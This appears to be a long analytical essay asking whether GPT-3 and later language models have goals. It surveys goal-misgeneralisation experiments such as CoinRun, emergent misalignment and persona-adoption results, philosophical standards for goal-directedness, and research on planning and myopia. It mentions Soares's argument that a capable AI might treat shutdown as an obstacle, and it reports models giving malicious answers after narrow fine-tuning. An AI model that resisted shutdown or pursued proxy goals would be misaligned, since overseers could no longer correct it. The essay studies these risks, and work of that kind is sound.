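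Even when two of these goals call for different outputs, it can be hard to tell which one the model has. An unreliable predictor that aims at accuracy will fail on unfamiliar text, and so would a collection of habits. GPT-3 made many mistakes that fit either description.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) published what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of it. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward.

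In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, a paper promoting their company's method for preventing this failure. Their ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved right and jumped at random. The agent mostly collected coins that happened to be in its way, and its small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters.

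Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall. They gave it levels with an end wall that it could walk through, and all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The system also had a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the agent's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the same reward had produced different proxies for the coin in the two parts of the system, moving right in the agent and being near the wall in the critic.

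In CoinRun, the same updates taught the agent to jump and to run right, which confirms that capability and goal can form together. Such a goal may be wrong even when the reward is exactly what the designers wanted. The agent's perfect training scores did not reveal the problem. This is a difficulty for Garfinkel's expectation that developers will notice bad goals while their systems are still weak, although in this case developers could find the problem just by moving a coin.

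When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. The kinds of obstacles hadn't changed, so the agents presumably needed much the same skills. A small change in the training data therefore gave the agent a different goal without a separate stage for installing it. This is some evidence that people can change what a system pursues and keep what it can do, which is the half of process orthogonality that couldn't be tested with GPT-3.

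In later experiments, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested whether failed agents were just confused by the new levels. It scored them on the proxy goal, which had played no part in their training. The agents scored well, so they still had the skill to pursue a goal.

But "goal" here means little more than a consistent direction of behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. A habit of moving right and jumping over things would explain most of what the agent did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain how an AI system can generalise wrongly from its training.

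Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for more structure in such goals. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some on one object and others on two in succession. They gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between. A single score for each object predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, even though training had not required consistent preferences. Agents trained on a second object remained partly attracted to features of the first.

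These agents usually favoured shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So even in toy worlds, it is hard to predict which feature of a goal an agent will learn.

### Similar results in language models

An early language-model example is closer to GPT-3. DeepMind's Gopher, announced in 2021, was given a few worked examples of evaluating expressions in its prompt, and then asked redundant questions when it had to evaluate new ones. The essay *more examples of goal misgeneralization* counts this as the same kind of failure. The examples in the prompt misled Gopher, so its mistake is little evidence of any lasting goal in its weights. People usually set GPT-3 tasks through examples in the prompt too.

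In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a clearer separation into a small model, Gemma 3 1B. They used 1,500 sample answers from two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A correctly and refuses to answer those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. After training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

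The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model still had the ability to answer those labelled B. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model became Bob and the results were reversed. They found the same general pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

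Barzdukas and colleagues say that their setup is deliberately simple and may not resemble failures that arise naturally. "Goal" is also a generous word for refusing questions with a certain label. Still, the experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can select a tendency that makes a language model refuse the same questions elsewhere.

More natural examples come from training on narrow material. Researchers found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found similar effects in other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reports that training on archaic bird names led a model to write as if it were still the nineteenth century. It also reports that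 a model adopted the persona of Hitler after training on 90 individually harmless facts that matched his biography.

In all these cases, the training examples fit both a narrow lesson and a broad one, and the model learned the broad one. The loss for bird names, for example, does not refer to the nineteenth century. But the results fit the character view at least as well as the idea of a hidden aim, since a writer who uses old bird names probably lived in the nineteenth century.

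### Long tasks and wanting

Soares has a different argument for expecting capable systems to have goals. He was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and that researchers who had predicted otherwise should admit it. Soares replied in 2023 that models not wanting much was more or less the same fact as their being bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects.

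Soares argues that long tasks go wrong in ways nobody foresees, so a system that finishes them reliably has to notice each problem, find a way around it, and return to its original target instead of taking up a new one. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and he makes no claim about feelings or about how the system works inside. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might reasonably start to talk about what a blender wanted if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

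He adds that, as with evolution, the target need not be the one used in training. An AI system could learn to overcome obstacles in pursuit of things that were only correlated with its training objective, and it might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

GPT-3 had very little of the ability this argument requires, because its context was short and it tended to lose coherence in longer samples. It also didn't return to a target after an interruption. If a prompt described the plans for a village fête and then mentioned that the hall had burned down, GPT-3 might have the villagers put up a tent, or it might turn the text into a news report about the fire, since both are plausible continuations. A system with the goal of making the fête happen would keep steering the text back to it.

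Soares thinks of wanting as a matter of degree, so his argument implies that GPT-3 wanted hardly anything. It also implies that GPT-3 is poor evidence about systems that can do long tasks, as many now can. One weakness of the argument is that a system can persist because a user told it to. It may work around every obstacle to finish one user's task, then pursue something completely different for the next user. The argument therefore shows that a capable system needs a target while it works, but not that it has a lasting target of its own.

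### How much to assume

A common reply is that a hidden goal is an extra assumption. One participant in an online discussion of GPT-3 suspected that some worries about it contain a less obvious version of a mistake that is easy to see with a graphing calculator. The participant imagined someone warning that the calculator is safe only because it is too stupid to see that murdering its owner would help it multiply numbers, and that better calculators will therefore eventually kill us.

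Another participant answered that we know how a calculator works because engineers wrote its program, whereas all we know about GPT-3 is that training strengthened whatever predicted text well. This is a good reason not to rule out a learned goal, but not a reason to believe in any particular one. To get through training with an unrelated goal, a network would have to predict as well as an ordinary predictor and also keep track of when good predictions served that goal, and nothing GPT-3 did has to be explained that way.

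The reply is weaker against simple proxies. The CoinRun agent learned "move right" in place of the goal of getting the coin, rather than in addition to it, and "move right" was probably easier to learn. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be common, because many more goals fit the training data by coincidence than for the right reason, and some of the coincidental ones are bound to be simpler than the intended goal.

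For GPT-3, though, plain prediction may be the simplest goal that fits the training. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the real objective or that give more frequent feedback. The CoinRun agent got a reward only at the end of a level, while GPT-3's training scored every token, so no proxy could give more frequent feedback. The variety of the text also ruled out many proxies. A goal of writing correct sums would have raised the loss on a child's worksheet with mistakes in it, and a goal of telling the truth would have raised it on novels and conspiracy websites. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made the CoinRun agent miss it much less often, so 300 billion tokens of varied text should have done much to keep GPT-3 from learning a proxy.

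But during training GPT-3 always continued other people's text, just as the coin in CoinRun's training levels was always at the right. The training gave GPT-3 no feedback about what to do when its own words became part of the text, which happened whenever someone used it.

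## What it takes to have a goal

People can disagree about whether the same behavior shows that GPT-3 has a goal, because they have different standards for having one. Garfinkel asks only whether it is sometimes useful to describe a system as trying to do something, while Hubinger and colleagues look for a search inside the network. Philosophers and computer scientists have defended several other standards, which are easiest to compare by applying each one to the same text.

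Suppose someone gives GPT-3 three news articles and then the headline "Council votes to close swimming pool". GPT-3 writes a 200-word story about a pool, a council and a swimming club that don't exist. In the story, the council leader says the repairs would cost too much, and the chair of the club promises to fight the decision.

### Whatever predicts the behaviour best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, then it really has those beliefs and desires. Such views are called interpretationism. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) write that interpretationists think a system has beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

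*What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) describes Dennett's three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that the system will do what its makers, or evolution, shaped it to do. In the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and needs, and expect it to act rationally. For example, if an animal is thirsty and can see water, we can predict that it will walk to the water without knowing anything about its brain.

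This resembles Garfinkel's definition, but Dennett adds two restrictions. We should take the intentional stance only if it gives predictions we can't feasibly get from the other two stances. We also shouldn't attribute more specific beliefs and desires than the predictions need. A thermostat, for example, can't tell a room from anything else it might control, so at most it believes that something is too something.

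The best argument for this standard is that it works on systems too complicated to predict in any other way. Frankish asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine (in another trial, it answered Paris). After answering Berdychiv, it said that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to visit the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Someone could have predicted all of these answers by attributing to ChatGPT the single belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Nobody could have predicted them by tracing billions of parameters, and from the design stance one could predict only that the answers would be appropriate. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* similarly argues that we can understand a hammer or an ordinary program from the design stance, but not a system whose output looks like a person's.

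Frankish attributes millions of beliefs to ChatGPT but only one basic desire. He compares it to a chess computer. The simplest desire that makes sense of the computer's moves is a desire to play chess, not a desire for enjoyment or to pass the time. Similarly, he thinks ChatGPT wants only to play what he calls the chat game, which requires replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

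GPT-3 had no training in conversation, so its game would have to be a different one, such as continuing any document the way its writer would. This is the plausible-text view again, and it isn't obvious that a desire to continue documents passes Dennett's test. Frankish argues that it isn't useful to describe a chatbot as wanting to predict the next word. To predict the chatbot's behavior from that desire, we would also have to attribute very detailed beliefs about sequences of words to it, and the design stance would work about as well. The document game has a milder form of the same problem, because we can already expect GPT-3 to continue a news story as a news story from knowing how OpenAI trained it.

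The intentional stance helps much more with the people in the story. Once we know the council leader wants to close the pool, we can predict that his next remark will be about the cost of repairs, or perhaps falling visitor numbers. So by this standard, we can attribute goals to the characters more readily than to GPT-3.

The main difficulty in attributing goals to language models is that their behavior is unstable. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change to a prompt can change what a model does, so it is hard to see the model as using many different means to reach one end. For example, if we remove the three news articles from GPT-3's prompt, it may write a tweet instead of a news article.

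Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible replies. One is that each session with a model produces a new agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in yesterday's poetry. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the model's behaviour. GPT-3 was not trained to please anyone, but its single goal could be to continue the document. The goals belong to something like a character under the first reply, and to the model itself under the second.

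Later models provide better evidence for interpretationists. Coding agents divide a large task into smaller ones, run tests and revise plans that fail, and Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. But they leave the question open, pointing out that the user sets the agent's objective, that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and that several layers of training and instruction influence its behaviour with no clear order of priority.

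### A state inside the network

Suppose a program stored a finished news story for every possible headline and printed the right one on request. It could produce the same 200 words as GPT-3, but few people would say it was trying to do anything. Representationalists, such as the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think that to have a goal, a system needs an internal state that represents an outcome and plays the right part in producing behaviour. The stored-story program has no such state, so on this view it has no goal.

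Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do at least represent things. Their main example is a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. Li and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read the position from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were wrong about whether a square was black, white or empty only 1.7% of the time. The researchers had left a quarter of the possible openings out of the model's training, and it did equally well on games that began with them.

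This is good evidence that a network can learn about what a sequence describes by predicting it. It isn't evidence of a desire, because a network can represent the position on a board without favouring either player. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have representations, but conclude that it remains unclear whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

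*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. It should be accurate, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across many subjects and typically help produce the system's output. The last condition carries over most directly to goals, and *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a test of it. Language models report consistent preferences when asked to choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives. The researchers gave models chances to bring about the outcomes they had said they preferred, and measured the quality of their work. The quality changed when the researchers used the prompt to urge the models to try harder, give them a role to play or suggest that the task was harmful, but not when better work would have led to a preferred outcome.

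So a model can have a consistent pattern of answers about what it prefers without that pattern driving its other behaviour. In Marks and colleagues' coin-toss experiment, by contrast, a preference did affect what the model wrote. The results may differ because one experiment tested for effort and the other for a lean in a prediction. *What Do LLMs Want?* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found preferences in language models' economic choices, but also found that they could be steered, though less easily on complex tasks. A preference that a user can steer may still be a goal, but it is less likely to be a lasting one.

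In the swimming pool story, GPT-3 may well have had an internal state that tracked the council leader's wish to close the pool, like the unit for reviewers' opinions in Andreas's example. Such a state would affect what the council leader says. But representing a goal is different from having it. A biographer can understand Napoleon's ambitions in detail without wanting to invade Russia. As with the letters about the bypass, the wish would be GPT-3's own only if it pushed the whole story towards closing the pool.

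It is harder to tell whether the network has the goal of producing plausible text. This standard requires a state that represents plausible text as an outcome and guides the writing towards it. But the same story would result if the network only calculated which tokens were likely and the sampling program picked one.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will eventually be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-3. Instability is also a problem for representationalists. If a state guides the output under one prompt but not under a slightly different one, it is doubtful whether it functions as a desire.

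### No contact with the world and nothing to say

A reporter writes about a swimming pool to tell people what is happening to it. Sceptics about language models think GPT-3 had no such purpose. It had no way to find out whether the pool existed, and nothing changed for it if readers believed the story.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave an influential version of this argument in 2020. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable and learns to predict the messages sent between two people stranded on separate islands. It becomes good enough to stand in for one of them in small talk. But when the other is attacked by a bear and asks for help, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has learned only the form of the messages and not what they are about.

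Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, and that their output is therefore meaningless. This argument can't show that GPT-3 had no goals, because the absence of the relevant intentions is one of its premises. Lederman and Mahowald discuss a less drastic view, that a language model is like a library or a photocopier and even its new sentences get their meaning from the human text it learned from. They find this hard to reconcile with cases where a model coins a name for something new, because no human text has used the name before.

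Frankish gives the clearest reason to deny that a model wants to communicate. When we take the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People need to cooperate to survive, so it makes sense that they want to inform, warn and persuade each other. A language model has no needs and gains nothing by informing anyone.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to some of the sceptics' arguments. They see no reason why a person who could act only through text should lack beliefs and desires. They also point out that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. These replies make it more plausible that a model can know about swimming pools, but they do less to show that it wants to tell anyone about them.

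However, a system can have a goal without wanting to communicate. A mouse looking for cheese isn't trying to inform anyone, and a chess computer needs no contact with anything outside the game. The octopus has a goal when it pretends to be one of the islanders, whether or not it understands the messages. Frankish accepts that language models have no desire to communicate but still attributes one desire to them. The sceptical arguments are good reason to think that GPT-3 wasn't doing what a reporter does, but they don't rule out the goal of continuing the text.

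### "Just a next-token predictor"

A shorter argument is that GPT-3 can't have had goals because it was just a next-token predictor. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh painting consists of pigments in oil, and it is also a work of art.

A sceptic could add that prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever answer that it depends on what "everything" includes. If it includes understanding questions and changing one's mind, the sceptic has admitted that the model does these things, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion. This answer doesn't address a more modest claim the sceptic can make, that once we have explained the text we gain nothing by adding a goal. Dennett would recognise that as a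 fair challenge, and anyone who says a model has goals must answer it case by case.

Cappelen and Dever also object to treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children make things up and walk away in the middle of conversations, but nobody doubts that they have desires. So the fact that GPT-3 sometimes contradicted itself in a long story is only weak evidence that it had no goals. Its failure to return to a target after an interruption is stronger evidence, at least on Soares's view of wanting.

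The book's own position is that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever infer directly from ChatGPT's ability to answer questions and make suggestions that it has beliefs and desires. They defend this against objections based on things a model supposedly lacks, including a body and the capacity for pleasure. The argument applies less well to GPT-3, because it was much less clear that GPT-3 was answering anyone. Given the opening of a news story, it produced tweet-like replies, which made sense as text in a document but not as a response to the person who had typed the prompt.

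In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) are mainly concerned with how to explain what language models do. They quote Murray Shanahan, a proponent of the role-play view, who calls it "an engineering fact" that these models do next-token prediction. They reply that someone could equally say that a language model just multiplies numbers. We don't stop at that description, because developers adjusted the multiplications to make the model predict well. By the same reasoning, once developers adjust a model to answer questions or give advice, we shouldn't stop at describing it as a predictor either.

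Grzankowski and colleagues compare language models to two household products. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy once children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 is a product for displacing water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers don't seem to have changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better. Grzankowski and colleagues think chatbots are like Play-Doh because of their post-training. The original GPT-3 is more like WD-40. People used it to write news stories and translate, but OpenAI didn't adjust its weights for those uses, so on this argument it is still a next-token predictor.

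Grzankowski and colleagues' other argument does apply to GPT-3. Suppose one model is good at questions about baseball and another at questions about baking. Both predict the next token, so that alone can't explain the difference. It also can't explain why GPT-3 was much better at arithmetic than its smaller versions. To explain differences like these, we have to describe what each network learned about how words, sentences and whole documents fit together. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to biology, where some people once hoped to explain evolution entirely by genes, but biologists also had to consider how genes work together in organisms.

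The comparison shows that there is more to explain than the choice of each token, but not that the explanation must include a goal. A network could learn the structure of a news story without trying to write one.

### Why everything maximises something

Every system maximises some utility function, or score for outcomes. Some people say that a system has a goal if it maximises one, but this definition needs further conditions to exclude anything. For any behaviour, we can define a function that gives 1 to that behaviour in the situation where it happens and 0 to every alternative. A stone maximises the function that rewards lying still, and GPT-3 maximises the function that rewards writing exactly what GPT-3 writes.

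These functions are useless for predicting new behaviour, because we have to observe the behaviour before we can write them down. A claim about goals therefore needs an additional restriction. We could require the function to score only the results of an action and not the action itself, or to be too simple to contain a separate rule for every situation. We could also require it to predict what the system will do when circumstances change.

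MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the restriction to results in a formal version of Dennett's idea. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it is pursuing a certain utility function than if we assume it is choosing at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(D | what the system observes) − ln(1/n) ) ]

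Here π is the system's actual behaviour, E is the average over that behaviour, the sum runs over the system's decisions D, and n is the number of options at each decision. The alternatives π′ model an agent with the given utility function. For every level of success such an agent could have, they include the most random behaviour that achieves it, so an agent can be bad at pursuing its goal and still count as pursuing it.

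MacDermott and colleagues' example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is and goes one way. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The model of a cheese-seeking mouse that predicts this best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19, and that is the mouse's score. The formula gives these results for other mice:

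| Behaviour | Score for getting the cheese |
| --- | --- |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Goes either way at random | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 when the target is the cheese, but 0.69, the highest possible score, when the target is its own direction of movement. As with the stone's utility function, the result depends heavily on which target we choose.

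The measure has some sensible properties. For example, doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for something it can't affect. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they made the goal area larger, the agent's score for reaching it fell, because more kinds of behaviour would reach it anyway. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the area.

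### Measuring the swimming pool story

MacDermott and colleagues made this kind of calculation only for small grid worlds, not for GPT-3, but their results imply some of the answers. If we measure GPT-3 against its own text and always take its most probable token, it gets the highest possible score, ln 50,000, or about 10.8 per token. A program that printed "the" forever would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model against its own output.

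Suppose instead that the target is the fate of a real swimming pool. If nobody publishes the story, GPT-3 can't affect the pool, so it must score 0. If a newspaper publishes it, the score could be higher, but only if GPT-3's writing consistently favours one outcome.

A more promising target is getting readers to believe that a human wrote the story. Nearly every random string of tokens would fail, and GPT-3's short articles usually passed, so GPT-3 would probably score well. This target is close to the goal of producing plausible text, and it doesn't make the claim trivial, because readers could have judged that a machine wrote the articles.

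But even a high score wouldn't show that GPT-3 cared about readers. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for that step as for the target. GPT-3 can affect readers only through its text, so its score for the text, prompt included, will be at least as high as its score for readers, whether it aims to convince people or only to write in a certain way.

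The measure can also miss a goal that nobody thinks to test for, and it describes behaviour only in the circumstances tested. During training, for example, the CoinRun agent would have scored well on the goal of reaching the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might eventually identify the right targets by looking inside networks, which would bring their approach closer to representationalism.

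In principle, we could also apply the measure to the council leader. His decisions would be his lines in the story, the target would be whether the pool closes at the end, and GPT-3's continuation would serve as his environment. He might score high for closing the pool while GPT-3 scored 0, because the two calculations concern different decisions and different outcomes. The same 200 words then get the following verdicts:

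| Standard | Does GPT-3 have a goal? | Which goal? | Whose goal is it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best prediction of behaviour | Yes, on a generous reading | Continuing the document; closing or saving the pool | The first is the model's, the others are the characters' |
| Inner state that drives behaviour | Unknown, since outsiders can't examine the weights | Possibly plausible text | The model's, if the state exists; a record of a character's wishes isn't enough |
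| Contact with the world and intent to communicate | No | None | Nobody's |
| MEG, measured against GPT-3's own text | Yes, but trivially | Writing whatever it writes | The model's |
| MEG, measured against readers' judgements | Probably | Text that passes for human | The model's |
| MEG, measured against a real pool | No, if nobody publishes the story | None | Nobody's |
| MEG, measured against the pool in the story | Not by this measurement | Closing the pool, if the council leader's lines favour it | The character's |

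## Whether a text predictor plans ahead or tries to influence what it predicts

Someone who cared only about forecasting the weather accurately could study meteorology or move to a desert, where the weather changes less. If GPT-3 wanted accurate predictions the way people want things, it could likewise get better at predicting text or make the text easier to predict, for instance by ending every story with a familiar nursery rhyme. A far more capable system with that goal might try to make the world more predictable, which is why AI safety researchers care whether predictors try to influence what they predict.

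### Why pre-training doesn't reward steering

When GPT-3 makes a prediction in training, the next token is already fixed, because it comes from real text and not from the model's own output. Suppose that at some point in a passage, one writer in ten starts to recite the alphabet, which makes every later token certain. The other nine write something less predictable, which adds another 3 nats to the model's loss.

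| Probability the model gives to the alphabet | Average loss on real text | Average loss on its own writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, which matches the frequency | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| 0.9 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

A model that gave the alphabet a probability of 0.9 would make its own writing much easier to predict, but pre-training never calculates a loss on that writing. On real text, the inflated probability adds 1.76 nats to the loss without making the rest of the passage easier to predict, so the updates reduce it. In the discussion of *goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass*, one participant makes the same point about proofs. Writing reminders first might make the later steps of a proof easier for a model to predict, but training gives it no incentive to write them where they are unlikely to appear.

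A later essay, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), calls this kind of training "consequence-blind" because the model's outputs have no effect on the training data. Many recommender systems, by contrast, learn from clicks on their own recommendations, so a system that made its users' tastes more predictable could score better.

Janus adds that the assumption breaks down once developers train models on AI-written text. GPT-3's training text predated the model, so it couldn't contain GPT-3's output, but later models may train on text written by earlier ones. Suppose a chatbot comes up with a good way to explain a formula, and its users copy the explanation into blogs and papers. Training the next model on those pages strengthens whatever produces that explanation. Over several generations, this process could favour habits that spread, even if no model has the goal of spreading them.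 The text is still fixed within each training run, however.

### Preparing for later tokens

Pre-training can reward a model for preparing to predict text further on. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network in which the calculation at each position can use internal results from earlier positions. If θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, the adjustment to θᵢ depends on

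∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₂/∂θᵢ + …

The first term improves the prediction at position i, and the rest change the calculation there to improve later predictions. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the training program adds these adjustments together. In a detective story, for example, identifying the murderer when the crucial clue appears may not help predict the next word, but it helps a lot when the detective names the culprit a page later. A model may therefore use less computation on the current token to prepare for later ones. Giving a worse prediction than the best one it has computed still has no benefit.

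Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tried to measure how much of this preparation happens. Other researchers had found that a model's internal state at one position contains information about tokens several places ahead. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations, which they called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model calculates something that doesn't help with the current token but will help with later ones. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the current token happens to help with later ones too. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models by dropping every term in the sum above except the first. These models could still read results from earlier positions, but training never shaped those results for later use.

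The first test used an invented task that a small network can hardly do without pre-caching. At each position, the network received a random number x and a switch. The right answer was x when the switch was off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions when it was on. Even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, the ordinary network calculated and stored each sine as the number arrived, although it would never need about 90% of them. The ordinary network's loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a program that always answered zero.

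Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss in nats |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading an ordinary model's earlier results | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

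Access to the earlier text reduced the loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model achieved all but 0.12 nats of that reduction. The third model could use all its computation to predict the next token because another model had done the preparation, yet its loss was only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's. So preparing for later tokens made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the current one.

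The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia family of models, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion. Wu and colleagues started these runs from networks that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of unlearning that training. GPT-3 is about 60 times larger than the largest of these models and could take in far more than 64 tokens, so it probably prepared for later text more than they did, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

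### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known example of a language model preparing for later text is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhyming couplets, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word or rhyme. They used the copy to trace which features led to each word, then checked the results by changing the activity of those features in the real model.

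When the first line ended in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line that ended in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to find a rhyme only when it got to the end of that line. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line, because a comparison was a good way to reach "rabbit".

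When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed only if they did this at the line break. They also activated "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with that word 70% of the time. One poem began with the moon's gentle light, and without intervention Claude's second line ended in "peaceful night". With "rabbit" activated, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

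When the researchers changed one word in the model's internal state, the rest of the line changed to fit it, so it seems fair to call this planning. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so we can't be sure that pre-training alone produced the ability. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the rhyme study as qualitative, proposes much simpler tests of the same behaviour, and applies them to rhymes and question answering.

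Next-token prediction can be expected to produce this sort of planning for a good reason. Poets often choose a rhyme first and write towards it, so a model that has guessed the rhyme can better predict the words before it. The guess may also help the model predict the first word of the line, in which case it would count as a breadcrumb. Such plans may not reach far, though. Xu (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for signs of later steps and answers in models' internal states as they reasoned in writing, and found that precise planning extended only a short way ahead.

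### Planning a text and trying to affect the world

Suppose GPT-3 is writing its story about the council that votes to close a swimming pool. While writing the opening sentence, it might already have an internal state that prepares for the swimming club's promise to fight the decision, which would be a plan for the text. GPT-3 would be trying to affect the world only if it included the promise because of what that would lead readers to do, such as turning up at the next council meeting.

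To try to influence readers, the network would also have to predict how they would react, and something in it would have to favour one reaction over another. The rhyme experiment doesn't provide evidence of either. "Rabbit" was a good ending because it rhymed and made sense, regardless of how readers reacted. A model could plan a whole novel in this way without favouring any particular reaction to it.

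### Forecasts that make themselves true

A preference for accurate predictions could become a preference about the world if the predictions affect what happens. Suppose a system publishes the probability of some event, and people react in such a way that the forecast is always correct. If it publishes 5%, the event becomes 5% likely, and if it publishes 95%, the event becomes 95% likely. For a forecast p, the average loss is then −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p):

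| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0.199 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
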